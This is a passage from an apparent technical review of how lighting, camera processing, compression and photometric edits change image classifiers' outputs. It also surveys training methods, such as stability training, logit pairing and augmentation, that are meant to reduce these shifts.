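The edits tested so far all alter a finished image file, whereas a change of lighting or camera affects the picture before the file is made. A claim about ordinary photographs therefore also needs evidence from real photographs of the same scene taken under different lighting or with different cameras, even though these usually differ in several properties at once.

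### What a camera changes and an edit does not

Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, describe three camera settings that brighten a picture, each with a side effect. A slower shutter lets in light for longer but blurs anything that moves. A wider aperture, the opening in the lens, leaves less of the scene in focus. A higher ISO, the sensor's sensitivity setting, can add noise. After the shot, the camera removes the tint of the lighting (white balance), reduces noise, adjusts tones and usually compresses the file.

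These steps depend on one another. In a dim room, automatic exposure lengthens the shutter time and raises the ISO, so the picture may be as bright as one taken in daylight but blurrier and noisier.

An edit also can't restore detail that the sensor never recorded. If a bright sky clips in the sensor, darkening the file only turns the white grey. Shadows lose detail because random variation is larger relative to the signal in dim light. A point on the sensor that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100 from shot to shot, or 1 per cent. With a hundredth of the light, it collects 100 photons and varies by about 10, or 10 per cent. Multiplying the signal by 100 restores the brightness but leaves the variation at 10 per cent. In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) give such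 losses as a reason to test with real cameras.

In the usual encoding, pixel values grow roughly with the light raised to the power 1/2.2, so doubling the light multiplies them by only about 1.37. Cameras also make tone adjustments, which can differ between parts of a picture. *Deepfakes* (2025) points out that phones now compute a photograph from several shots and give the user only partial control. *Controlled-illumination smartphone imaging for quantitative turbidity measurement and cross-device transfer* (2026) notes that sharpening, compression and software updates can also make phone pictures differ.

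### Wrong white balance

Researchers have isolated white balance better than any other step in a camera's processing. If a camera misjudges the colour of the lighting, the whole picture takes on a blue or orange tint. The tint colours even a grey wall, which a hue edit would leave grey. It is hard to imitate by multiplying the red, green and blue values of a finished file, because the camera applies further non-linear steps after balancing the colours.

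Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, modelled how white balance and picture style change a photograph's colours. They used 1,797 correctly balanced photographs and ten other versions of each, made with five colour temperatures and two picture styles. To tint a new picture, their program finds the 25 photographs with the most similar colours and blends the formulas that turn those into their tinted versions. They made ten versions of nearly every ImageNet validation picture, 491,010 in all. On these versions, the accuracy of six networks fell by 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points. ResNet-50 lost 11.1 points, about as much as the older AlexNet.

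Those pictures were still edited files. In a smaller test, Afifi and Brown started from 518 raw files, which hold the sensor's readings before most processing. They developed each file with several white-balance settings in Adobe's software, which closely imitates a camera's own processing. They then used the resulting images to test two networks trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Network | Automatic white balance | Various settings | Various settings, then corrected |
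|---|---|---|---|
| SmallNet | 46.7 per cent | 40.4 per cent | 46.1 per cent |
| AlexNet | 79.2 per cent | 73.4 per cent | 77.2 per cent |

All versions of a picture come from the same exposure, so the loss of about 6 points is good evidence that colour processing alone can change a network's outputs. The last column supports this, because a program that removed the tint recovered most of the lost accuracy. The tinted pictures therefore still contained the information needed to classify them.

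The test has some weaknesses. Afifi and Brown changed the picture style along with the white balance, and they removed visibly tinted pictures from the automatic set, so the two sets may not match exactly. One of the five color temperatures is usually close to the correct one, so the average probably understates the effect of a strong tint. Afifi and Brown also didn't ask people to label the tinted pictures.

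*Improving the color accuracy of lighting estimation models* (2025) uses photographs of real scenes taken under different white-balance settings. Its models estimate the lighting in a scene rather than name objects, but here too, correcting the white balance before running the model improved the results, and did so more than any of the changes to training in the comparison.

### One picture, five phones

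In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) compared whole cameras. They mounted five phones in front of a computer screen in a darkened room and photographed pictures of bottles, purses and backpacks from five angles. They ran all the photographs through the same network, MobileNetV2, and checked its predictions by hand.

Accuracy differed little between the phones, at 59 to 64 per cent. But for 14 to 17 per cent of the pictures, the network was right with at least one phone and clearly wrong with at least one other. Cidon and colleagues call this rate instability. It is not comparable with a flip rate between two pictures, because five phones create more chances for the results to differ. If the network normally recognised 60 per cent of the pictures, and each phone had an independent 5 per cent chance of causing an error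 on any of these, instability would be about 14 per cent.

They next took raw files from two of the phones and varied one step at a time.

| What varied | Accuracy | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality (100, 85 or 50) | 54.0 to 54.5 per cent | 7.6 per cent |
| File format (JPEG, PNG, WebP or HEIF) | 53.9 to 55.2 per cent | 9.7 per cent |
| Program that developed the raw file | 50.0 or 54.8 per cent | 14.1 per cent |

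The compression results are striking because people can hardly see the differences between the files. The phones' processors and operating systems mattered very little. When five phones ran the network on identical JPEG files, instability was 0.64 per cent, apparently because some phones decoded them differently. Instability fell to zero with PNG files.

When Cidon and colleagues developed raw files from both phones with the same program, instability between the phones fell by only 11.5 per cent on average. This casts doubt on their conclusion that most of the instability comes from the way phones process images, because shared processing should then have helped more. Part of the explanation may be that phones also process "raw" files before releasing them. Differences between the lenses and sensors could also account for the remaining instability.

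A network can classify two nearly identical photographs from the same phone differently. A Samsung Galaxy S10 on a fixed mount photographed a water bottle twice, about a second apart. The two pictures looked identical, but the network labelled one "water bottle" and the other "bubble". This is one selected example, and Cidon and colleagues report that instability was much lower within a phone than between phones. In most unstable cases, the network's confidence was low for both answers, which suggests that the pictures were already close to a boundary between classes. In a smaller group, its confidence was very high for the picture from one phone but not for the picture from the other.

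*Do Waste Classifiers Recognise Items They Have Never Seen?* (2026) compares the accuracy of three networks on photographs from two phones. In 11 of 13 classes of waste, accuracy differed by at most 3.6 points between the phones. For mango and potato peel, it differed by 9.7 to 27.6 points, but one phone had taken all the pictures of the hardest objects in those classes. These results don't contradict those of Cidon and colleagues, who also found similar accuracies across phones. Measuring instability requires photographs of the same object from both phones.

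### Neighbouring video frames

Video supplies many nearly identical pictures without editing. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) collected 57,897 frames in 3,139 sets, and human experts checked that the frames in each set looked alike. The median loss of accuracy was 16 points on one of their two datasets and 10 on the other. These are worst-case figures, because a network gets credit for a set only if it labels every frame correctly, and a set has 18 frames on average. The typical difference between two neighbouring frames is much smaller. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (2019) tested 24 networks and found that they were more likely to label two frames correctly when the frames were closer together in time.

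*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measures something similar in drone footage, using models that label every pixel. Between one sampled frame and the next, 16 to 29 per cent of pixels changed label, depending on the model. Correcting for the drone's movement by aligning the frames using the known camera position reduced one model's average across five scenes only from 30.2 to 26.2 per cent.

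These results are weak evidence about the effects of brightness or colour, because the object's angle, camera shake and compression may also change between frames, and any of these can alter the output.

### Camera traces in image encoders

The studies of phones and video counted labels, so they can't show how far a change of camera moves a representation. Ramos and colleagues measured this in 2025 with the 47 encoders from the first section. They first tested whether an encoder's embeddings contain information about how a picture was made or processed. They left each encoder unchanged and trained a simple linear classifier to predict this information from the embeddings. If the classifier does better than guessing, the embeddings contain the information.

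The processing tests used ImageNet pictures saved with one of six JPEG settings, three amounts of sharpening, three sizes or four resizing methods. The JPEG settings are all common, and their differences are hard to see. Guessing would identify the JPEG setting in 17 per cent of pictures, but the classifier identified it in more than 80 per cent when using the best CLIP-type encoders. Processing was generally hardest to identify with encoders that learned without labels or captions, such as DINO.

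Facts about the camera are harder to test because people photograph different things with different cameras, so a classifier might identify a phone by recognising a plate of food. Ramos and colleagues therefore collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera data, kept each photographer's pictures in either the training set or the test set, and covered the central 95 per cent of every picture, leaving a border too narrow for the encoders to recognise objects. Random guessing among nine camera makers gives 11 per cent accuracy. Every CLIP-type encoder exceeded 20 per cent, and some exceeded 30. The classifiers also predicted shutter time, aperture and ISO better than chance. These settings do not measure how bright the picture is, since a long shutter time often just makes up for weak light.

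They next looked at whole photographs and counted how many of each one's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, either a smartphone or a conventional digital camera.

| Encoder | Neighbours from the same camera type |
|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 70.0 per cent |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 59.0 per cent |
| MoCo v3 ViT-B | 58.3 per cent |
| ConvNeXt-B | 57.1 per cent |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 54.1 per cent |
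| ViT-H/14, trained on labels | 53.1 per cent |

With equal numbers of both camera types, chance would give 50 per cent, so CLIP's figure is high and the last two are close to chance. Some of CLIP's neighbours may share a camera type because phone owners photograph similar subjects, a weakness that the test with covered pictures avoided.

In the strongest test, which rules out that explanation, Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a smartphone and once with an older digital camera, using automatic exposure and white balance. Each photograph served as a search query, and the encoder had to rank the matching photograph from the other camera first. The other pictures in the search came either all from the query's camera type or all from the matching photograph's.

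All 47 encoders found the partner more often when the distractors came from the partner's camera type. In the worst cases, an encoder that found the partner almost every time under that condition fell below 85 per cent when the distractors shared the query's camera type. In those cases, a photograph of something else was nearer to the query than a photograph of the same thing from another camera for more than 15 per cent of queries. This test resembles Wu and colleagues' comparison, but with a change of camera instead of an edit. It is better evidence because it includes a control and reports how often the search failed.

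The failures still don't mean that the camera matters as much as the subject. As in Wu and colleagues' search, a search fails if even one distractor is nearer than the partner, and here there were up to 729 distractors. If each had an independent 1 in 4,500 chance of being nearer, 15 per cent of searches would fail. Forty per cent of the pictures came from two cameras, an iPhone XR and a Canon compact, so the exact figures may depend heavily on those cameras.

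The experiment shows that the camera leaves a trace, but this trace can't be attributed to any one photometric edit because the paired photographs differ in lens, sensor, sharpening, noise, tone and compression as well as colour. *Evaluating Deep Learning and Traditional Approaches Used in Source Camera Identification* (2025) reports 90 per cent accuracy when using features of the JPEG compression to identify which of four phones had taken a picture, so a trace need not involve brightness or colour.

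Ramos and colleagues also tested when such traces do harm. They classified ImageNet pictures by the labels of their nearest neighbours. Accuracy fell only slightly when all the comparison pictures had a different JPEG setting from the test picture. For some encoders, it fell much more when pictures of the wrong classes shared the test picture's setting and pictures of the right class did not. A shift common to all pictures therefore does little damage, as in the simplified model of Bao and colleagues, but a shift that coincides with class can mislead a classifier. This can easily happen by accident, for example if a hospital photographs one disease with a newer camera.

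### Photographing the same picture at different exposures

To study exposure by itself, Baek and colleagues rephotographed existing pictures for their 2024 dataset, ImageNet-ES. They showed 2,000 ImageNet pictures from 200 classes on a screen in a dark room and photographed each one with the room lights on and off, using automatic exposure and a grid of manual settings. The dataset has 202,000 photographs. In the test half, the manual grid combines three values each of ISO, shutter time and aperture, giving 27 settings.

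| Network | Original file | Automatic exposure | Average of manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 32.2 | 50.2 | 80.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1 | 51.4 | 58.1 | 83.8 |
| Largest OpenCLIP model | 94.7 | 79.1 | 77.6 | 94.7 |
| Largest DINOv2 model | 94.7 | 84.3 | 79.6 | 94.2 |

The figures are accuracies in per cent. With the best setting, photographing a screen lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by only about 6 points, so the screen didn't prevent recognition. Poor settings lowered it far more, but the grid covered a wide range. The longest shutter time was 250 times the shortest, the highest ISO was 64 times the lowest, and the widest aperture let in about 10 times as much light as the narrowest. Together, these differences make the signal about 160,000 times as strong at one end of the grid as at the other. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that some photographs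 lost essential features, so many errors at the extremes are due to the photographs rather than the network.

Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting for eight of the eleven networks, even though the manual settings include extreme ones. Baek and colleagues explain that automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that people like, which may not suit a network. Another possible explanation is that the camera set the exposure badly in these unusual conditions. Baek and colleagues also noticed that networks sometimes did best on pictures that people found hard to interpret. They give examples of this but don't report a test of human accuracy.

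Switching the room lights on or off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points with automatic exposure, but by up to 18.2 points at a fixed manual setting. A screen gives off its own light, which limits the effect of the room lights. For *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), Baek, Han and colleagues therefore built ImageNet-ES-Diverse from printed pictures. They took 192,000 photographs of 1,000 prints under six lighting conditions, again with automatic exposure and 27 manual settings.

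Lens, a method tested on both datasets, photographs a scene at several settings and keeps the picture for which the network gives its top label the highest probability. Averaged over twelve networks, Lens raised accuracy over automatic exposure from 34.2 to 59.8 per cent on the printed pictures and from 59.8 to 85.6 per cent on the screen pictures. An ideal method that always picked a setting with a correct answer, if there was one, would reach 77.3 per cent on the prints and 95.4 per cent on the screen pictures. The screen figure is higher than the 90.7 per cent on the original files, which shows how much 27 attempts per picture can raise measured accuracy.

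Digital edits didn't provide the same benefit. In *Measurement Plasticity*, Im, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested seven methods that help CLIP adapt to each new picture, using the photographs taken with automatic exposure. Most of these methods combine CLIP's predictions for several altered copies of the picture. When the team added copies with random changes to hue, saturation and brightness, accuracy fell in 13 of 14 comparisons and rose by 0.05 points in the other. The team's own method, which combines photographs taken at several exposures, reached 87.9 per cent on the screen pictures, compared with at most 58.2 per cent for the other methods. This fits the idea that an edit can't recover lost detail, although carefully correcting each picture would test that idea better than random edits do.

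### The same benchmark in a different rig

All these comparisons start from the benchmark's photographs with automatic exposure, and in November 2026 Yuan and colleagues found that those photographs depend heavily on the test setup. They reprinted 20 of the 1,000 pictures behind ImageNet-ES-Diverse and photographed them in four new setups, which used the same camera, five light levels and the 27 manual settings but differed in print size and zoom.

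| Setup | Automatic exposure | Lens | Average of manual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released benchmark | 28.4 | 49.0 | 19.8 |
| Small print | 53.9 | 52.3 | 31.2 |
| Small print, zoomed in | 60.9 | 59.5 | 37.4 |
| Large print | 86.3 | 85.1 | 56.4 |
| Large print, zoomed in | 87.6 | 87.0 | 58.9 |

These are average accuracies of twelve network configurations on the same 20 pictures. In the released benchmark, Lens was about 21 points ahead of automatic exposure. In all four new setups, automatic exposure was ahead by 0.6 to 1.6 points, but a gap that small means little with only 20 pictures. The differences of 25 to 59 points between the released benchmark and the new setups are too large to attribute to the small number of pictures, since every row uses the same ones.

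Yuan and colleagues suggest several explanations. The released photographs look darker and blurrier than the new ones, which could come from the printing, the focus or the cropping. The camera may also have set its exposure for the whole frame, which would leave a small print on a large white page too dark. The cameras and lamps differed as well. Yuan and colleagues can't choose between these explanations because the original print files and uncropped photographs are not public.

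The paper's table shows that, in the new setups, a larger print raised accuracy with automatic exposure from 53.9 to 86.3 per cent. Better automatic exposure could explain only part of this gain, because the average for manual settings also rose, from 31.2 to 56.4 per cent. Much of the gain must therefore come from the print itself. Most of the small prints were only about 2 centimetres wide, compared with 13 for the large ones, so fine detail probably disappeared in the printing.

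Exposure still matters greatly in every setup. With large prints, average accuracy across the manual exposure settings was about 30 points lower than with automatic exposure, although that average again includes extreme settings. Print size had an equally large effect, and readers of the original benchmark could not have separated the two. An accuracy of 28 per cent in one rig therefore can't support a general statement about how networks respond to lighting.

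Yuan and colleagues also photographed four real objects, scale models of a dog, two cars and a frog, under three kinds of lighting. With automatic exposure, 62.5 per cent of answers were correct, compared with 51.4 per cent with Lens. Each network was tested on only twelve combinations of object and light, so a single answer changes its accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. The test is a useful check that the result doesn't depend on prints, but it can't show which method is better for real scenes.

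### What each study isolates

Readers can easily conclude too much from these studies because they all report that harmless-looking differences change a network's output. The table shows how precisely each study identifies the cause.

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What changed | How well it isolates a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw files, by Afifi and Brown | the exposure | white balance and picture style | well |
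| JPEG quality, by Cidon and colleagues | the raw photograph | compression | very well, but not a photometric change |
| Manual settings, by Baek and colleagues | the picture on the screen | exposure in large steps, with noise | partly, and only for that rig |
| Print size, by Yuan and colleagues | picture, camera and lighting | the test rig | well |
| Paired cameras, by Ramos and colleagues | the scene | everything in the camera | poorly |
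| Five phones, by Cidon and colleagues | the picture on the screen | everything in the phone | poorly |
| Video frames, by Shankar and colleagues | roughly the scene | movement, blur, light and compression | very poorly |

It is well established that, for ordinary, unattacked photographs, a change of camera or file format shifts the representations of many encoders, sometimes when people can't see the difference. This is the weakest of the three claims from the first section. There is also good evidence for the strongest claim, that the label can change, when the white balance is wrong or the compression changes. Most of that evidence comes from older or smaller networks such as AlexNet and MobileNetV2, and the labels of current models could change much less often.

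The middle claim has less support. Ramos and colleagues showed that changing the camera can move a picture's representation farther than some changes of subject do, but they didn't measure the typical distance between pictures of the same class. The effect was also much weaker in some encoders than in others.

None of these studies tests Wu and colleagues' claims about small changes of brightness, contrast or saturation. The smallest step in the ImageNet-ES test grid changes the light by a factor of about 3.2. In the usual encoding, that raises a medium grey from 118 to about 199, a larger increase than Wu and colleagues' strongest brightness edit produces.

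A tester could photograph a few hundred still objects with a camera on a tripod, in steady light and with fixed ISO, aperture and white balance. Lengthening the shutter time by about 26 per cent at each step would raise a medium grey by roughly 13 levels, close to the mildest published edit. Taking several shots at each setting would show how much the classifier's output varies through noise alone, and saving raw files would let the tester repeat the comparison without the camera's own processing. People would then label the darkest and brightest pictures, as they would for digital edits.

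## How training choices increase or reduce the shift

If ordinary training causes semantic discontinuity, different training should reduce it. Wu and colleagues attribute the problem to an objective that treats a photograph and its edited copy as separate examples with the same label. From that label, the network can learn that both pictures show a cat, but not that the edited picture is more like its original than like any other cat. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow had already made this argument about adversarial examples in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018).

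The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives the correct label. Suppose a photograph of a cat has logits of (8, 2, 0) and its brightened copy has logits of (12, 0, 5). The network gives "cat" a probability above 99.7 per cent for both pictures, and the two losses add up to less than 0.004. The Distance Score (DS) between the pictures is 45, but reducing it would barely lower the training loss.

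The example shows only that the objective allows a large distance between the two copies. Because the network uses the same weights for both, learning to recognise cats at any brightness may still bring the copies together.

### The penalty and its forerunner

The remedy that Wu and colleagues propose adds the distance to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + *α* × DS(*x*, *x*′),

where *x*′ is an edited or attacked copy of *x*, and *α* sets the weight of the penalty. They used a weight of 1.0.

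They acknowledge stability training as an earlier version of the idea. In *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016) found that JPEG compression could change a picture's representation about as much as replacing the picture with a dissimilar one. Their penalty compares each picture with a copy that has random noise in every pixel. The copy is used only in the penalty, so the network never has to predict its label. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because ordinary training on noisy copies had reduced their score on an image-ranking task from 7,312 to 5,065 at the stronger of two noise levels.

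Stability training worked on changes that the network had not been trained on. Among 650,000 pictures, the share with a distance below 0.1 between the original and a JPEG copy rose from 76 to 86 per cent. On ImageNet, accuracy rose from 61.1 to 67.9 per cent for heavily compressed pictures and hardly changed for the originals (77.8 per cent before, 77.9 after). The ranking score on unedited pictures also rose slightly, so the training had not simply made the network's outputs alike for all pictures. Zheng and colleagues tested compression, resizing and cropping, but no photometric edits.

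Wu and colleagues tested photometric edits with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. The penalty reduced DS for brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Larger weights reduced DS further but slightly lowered accuracy. They report these distances only for ResNet-18, not for the ResNet-50 on ImageNet on which they based their original claim. For both networks, they report accuracy on unaltered and attacked pictures.

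| Training | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, attacked | ResNet-50, unaltered | ResNet-50, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.99 | 9.34 | 73.42 | 0.49 |
| With penalty | 67.01 | 16.01 | 72.01 | 0.94 |
| Adversarial | 63.80 | 44.30 | 55.43 | 8.25 |
| Adversarial, with penalty | 59.62 | 54.04 | 50.66 | 32.55 |

With ordinary training, the penalty lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points on ImageNet and had no measurable effect on CIFAR-100, where the difference was two pictures out of 10,000. With adversarial training, which uses pictures altered to fool the model, the penalty lowered accuracy by more than 4 points on both datasets.

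Wu and colleagues don't say whether the ordinary networks also trained on edited copies, which would be an important control. If those networks trained only on unedited images, the smaller DS could come from training on edited copies rather than from the penalty.

Wu and colleagues' other results are weaker. With the penalty, accuracy fell faster on pictures with shifted colour layers, scrambled centres or shuffled tiles. They conclude that the network relied less on non-semantic information, but it may just have become worse at classifying damaged pictures. Their maps of the regions that influenced the network's outputs concentrate more on the main object, but cover only selected pictures. When they retrained the ordinary ResNet-18 for three other datasets, the penalty raised accuracy by only 0.05 to 0.35 points.

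In another test, 95 per cent of the training digits had a red background and 95 per cent of the test digits had a blue one. The penalty raised accuracy from 96.01 to 97.54 per cent. Wu and colleagues present this as a reduction in bias, but they don't describe any link between the background colour and the digit. If the edits included hue shifts, the training images also included backgrounds that were no longer red.

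### Smaller logits can look like greater stability

DS depends on the scale of the logits, so a network may lower the penalty just by making its logits smaller. Suppose a two-class classifier gives logits of (4, 0) for a photograph and (3, 0) for its copy.

| | Original logits | All logits halved |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, both pictures | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| DS | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Total loss with a weight of 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.58 |

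Halving the logits lowers the total loss, so training with the penalty favours it. But it also halves the distance to every other photograph, so the copy's neighbour rank doesn't change. Wu and colleagues report no neighbour ranks for the networks trained with the penalty, so their smaller DS could be partly or wholly an effect of scale. Zheng and colleagues' embeddings have a fixed length of 1, so scale can't explain their distances.

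In an experiment that works as a control, Kannan and colleagues applied a penalty of this kind to random pairs of unaltered pictures. Most pairs combined pictures from different classes. A network can't learn from such pairs which copy belongs to which original, but accuracy on attacked pictures still rose sharply. The researchers suspected that the penalty worked by making the logits smaller, so they penalised the size of the logits directly and got even better results on handwritten digits.

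These gains disappeared under stronger attacks. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) gave the attack more and larger steps and up to 10,000 random starting points. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 62.4 to 4.1 per cent for the network trained on random pairs and from 70.6 to 5.0 per cent for the one trained with a penalty on logit size. The penalties had made errors harder to find without removing them. This could also explain the rise from 9.34 to 16.01 per cent in the ordinary ResNet-18 of Wu and colleagues, because their attack used only ten steps.

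### Adversarial logit pairing and stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues achieved their largest gain, from 8.25 to 32.55 per cent, by combining the penalty with adversarial training. They note that this combination is equivalent to adversarial logit pairing, Kannan and colleagues' main method. Kannan and colleagues had reported a similar gain on ImageNet, from 3.9 to 27.9 per cent, against attacks of at most ten steps designed to produce a chosen wrong label.

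Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the publicly released model with up to 1,000 steps. Its accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, and 98.6 per cent of the attacks produced the attacker's chosen label. Plots of the loss around individual pictures suggested that ten steps had not been enough because the loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, so the attack took longer to find an error.

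Kannan and colleagues replied that their published figures came from models they had not released. The released model had also trained on unaltered pictures, without the adversarial training that the original paper mainly recommends. Mosbach and colleagues therefore tested the combination on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Ten-step attack | Strongest attack |
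|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| Penalty on random pairs | 48.5 | 12.2 | 0.7 |
| Half the pictures attacked | 46.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| Half attacked, with pairing | 45.2 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| All pictures attacked | 41.2 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| All attacked, with pairing | 37.0 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

In tests on 1,000 pictures, pairing raised accuracy against the strongest attack by 4.1 percentage points when half the training pictures were attacked. When all of them were attacked, it raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, well within the margin of error, and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 4.2 points. Mosbach and colleagues caution that even the larger gain may only mean that errors had become harder to find.

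Wu and colleagues again used a ten-step attack, so the network's accuracy under a stronger attack would be at most the 32.55 per cent they measured. The loss of almost 5 percentage points on unaltered pictures doesn't depend on the attack.

Resistance to attacks is also a poor predictor of resistance to photometric edits. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) report in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with the most severe contrast change from 85.66 to 55.29 per cent. They explain the drop by spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies across a picture. Attacks on ordinary networks mostly add fine detail, which has a high frequency. A network that learns to ignore fine detail relies more on broad areas of light and dark, which a contrast edit changes. Training on random noise had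 a similar effect, which is a reason to test contrast after stability training too.

The frequency explanation is incomplete. Yin and colleagues found that training a network on noise with the same average mix of frequencies as simulated fog reduced its accuracy under the densest fog from 74.3 to 46.3 per cent. AutoAugment, a more varied set of training edits that includes changes of brightness, contrast and colour, improved accuracy on nearly all the corruptions they tested.

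### Training on edits with and without a penalty

Testing the cause that Wu and colleagues propose requires comparing training on edited copies alone with training on the same copies plus a penalty. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10. Their contrast edits divided pixel values by two or four, inverted them as in a photographic negative, or did both. The networks trained only on the originals and the full negatives, so the test included versions they had never seen.

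Their invariance score is a form of neighbour rank. For each picture, they search all versions of all test pictures in the same class and take as many nearest neighbours as there are versions of one picture. The score is the share of these neighbours that are versions of the same picture. Shrinking all the logits by the same factor doesn't change the score. The table gives the CIFAR-10 scores in per cent.

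| Training | Contrast | Rotation | Loss of fine detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edited copies | 53.1 | 47.3 | 44.7 |
| Edited copies | 67.5 | 54.6 | 94.1 |
| Edited copies and squared distance between logits | 71.3 | 55.2 | 100 |

Edited copies alone produced between 79 and 92 per cent of the total gain in these three comparisons and the three on MNIST, although Wang and colleagues stress the benefit of the penalty. For contrast on CIFAR-10, the penalty added 3.8 points to the score, with a reported uncertainty of 2.3. It helped accuracy somewhat more. The share of pictures that the network classified correctly in every contrast version rose from 54.5 to 77.7 per cent with edited copies, and to 83.4 per cent with the penalty added.

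Training on edited copies as separate examples therefore brings the model's outputs for the copies closer to its outputs for the originals. On this evidence, most of the shift occurs because the model was not trained on the edit, and a smaller part occurs because training did not directly link each copy to its original. The images were small and negatives are a drastic edit, so the proportions could differ for mild brightness changes on ImageNet.

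Wang and colleagues recommend the squared distance between logits (DS) over five other penalties, although two of the others had higher invariance scores on CIFAR-10 with contrast edits. *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, also gives a mathematical argument for penalising distances. One of its assumptions is that the network already places each edited copy nearer to its own original than to any other picture. Because the proof assumes this property, which Wu and colleagues claim networks lack, it can't show that training produces it.

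A penalty may also do less harm when the edits are badly chosen. *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compares stability training with ordinary training on altered copies, using 200 ImageNet classes and a ResNet-18. After training on pictures that had been shrunk and enlarged again, even the best network without the penalty did nearly 10 per cent worse on JPEG files than a network with no such training. Stability training did not cause this drop. Poor settings also did less damage with stability training, probably because the altered copies never enter the classification loss. Laermann and colleagues tested noise, compression, resizing, rotation, cropping and attacks, but no photometric edits.

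Ramos and colleagues studied a larger model, a CLIP-type encoder. They had found that such encoders keep strong traces of how a camera or program produced a picture. To test whether weak edits to the training pictures were the reason, they trained an encoder on about 15 million captioned pictures, with and without colour jitter, random conversion to grey and random blur. They did this both from scratch and starting from an already trained model. The edits greatly reduced the traces of compression, sharpening and resizing, and the harm these traces did to classification. Camera traces also became weaker, but less consistently.

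This experiment used no penalty to tie the copies together, which counts against the strict version of Wu and colleagues' explanation. But a caption usually describes one particular picture, whereas more than a thousand ImageNet photographs share each label, so matching every edited version to the same caption ties the versions together indirectly. The experiment also can't separate the effect of colour jitter from that of blur, which is more relevant to sharpening and resizing. Ramos and colleagues also report a counterexample in SigLIP, another encoder trained on captions, which keeps weaker traces of JPEG compression even though its training did not include strong edits.

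### Robots that stopped using colour

Training on edited pictures can also remove information that the task needs. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, studied models that control a robot arm from camera pictures and a written instruction. In simulation, a carefully chosen spotlight cut the success rate of one such model, SmolVLA, from 58–89 per cent to zero in all three groups of tasks. After they trained the model on pictures with strong random changes, including any rotation of hue, the same kind of attack hardly affected it.

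The new model had achieved this by ignoring colour. When Watanabe and colleagues converted the camera pictures to grey, its success rates stayed within 3 percentage points of its rates with colour pictures, while the original model's fell to between 0 and 10 per cent. The simulated tasks rarely required the robot to tell objects apart by colour alone, so ordinary success rates did not reveal the problem.

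In a test with a real robot arm, the robot was told to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape. The third model in the table trained on the same changes of saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness as the second, but not on changes of hue.

| Training of SmolVLA | Normal light | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| No edits | 78.8 | 21.3 |
| All edits, including hue | 48.8 | 37.5 |
| All edits except hue | 95.0 | 88.8 |

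In 80 trials under normal light, the model trained on hue shifts succeeded 39 times and took the ball of the wrong colour 37 times, about what guessing would produce. The model trained without hue shifts failed only four times, and never by taking the wrong ball.

In this task, a large enough hue rotation turns a red ball blue, but the instruction and the recorded arm movement still refer to a red one. The model therefore trained on examples whose instructions named the wrong colour, and it learned to disregard colour.

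Leaving hue unchanged in training does not give a model an ability it lacks. In normal light, a second model, π0.5, succeeded in 47.5 per cent of trials when trained with no edits and 51.3 per cent when trained with all edits except hue. Every failure of the version trained with those edits involved the wrong ball. SmolVLA also had difficulty with similar hues, even when trained without hue shifts. When it had to tell red from pink, which differ mostly in saturation and brightness, that version succeeded in 82.5 per cent of trials in normal light and 72.5 per cent under the spotlight.

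The strength of the other edits also mattered. Success under the spotlight was 88.8 per cent with the full ranges of saturation factors (0–4) and brightness factors (0.2–3), but 45.0 per cent when these were limited to 0.5–1.5 and 0.8–1.2. It was 87.5 per cent when both hue and saturation were left unchanged, so the experiment doesn't show that saturation edits helped. Each of these variants had only 40 trials.

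### Choosing edits and checking the result

The right edits depend on what the model has to do.

| Use of the model | Edits for training | Penalty | Most important check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects by shape | all four, within the limits that viewers confirmed | optional | accuracy for each class |
| Telling classes apart by colour | brightness and contrast, and saturation if viewers confirm it; usually no hue | optional, with the same edits | pairs that differ only in colour |
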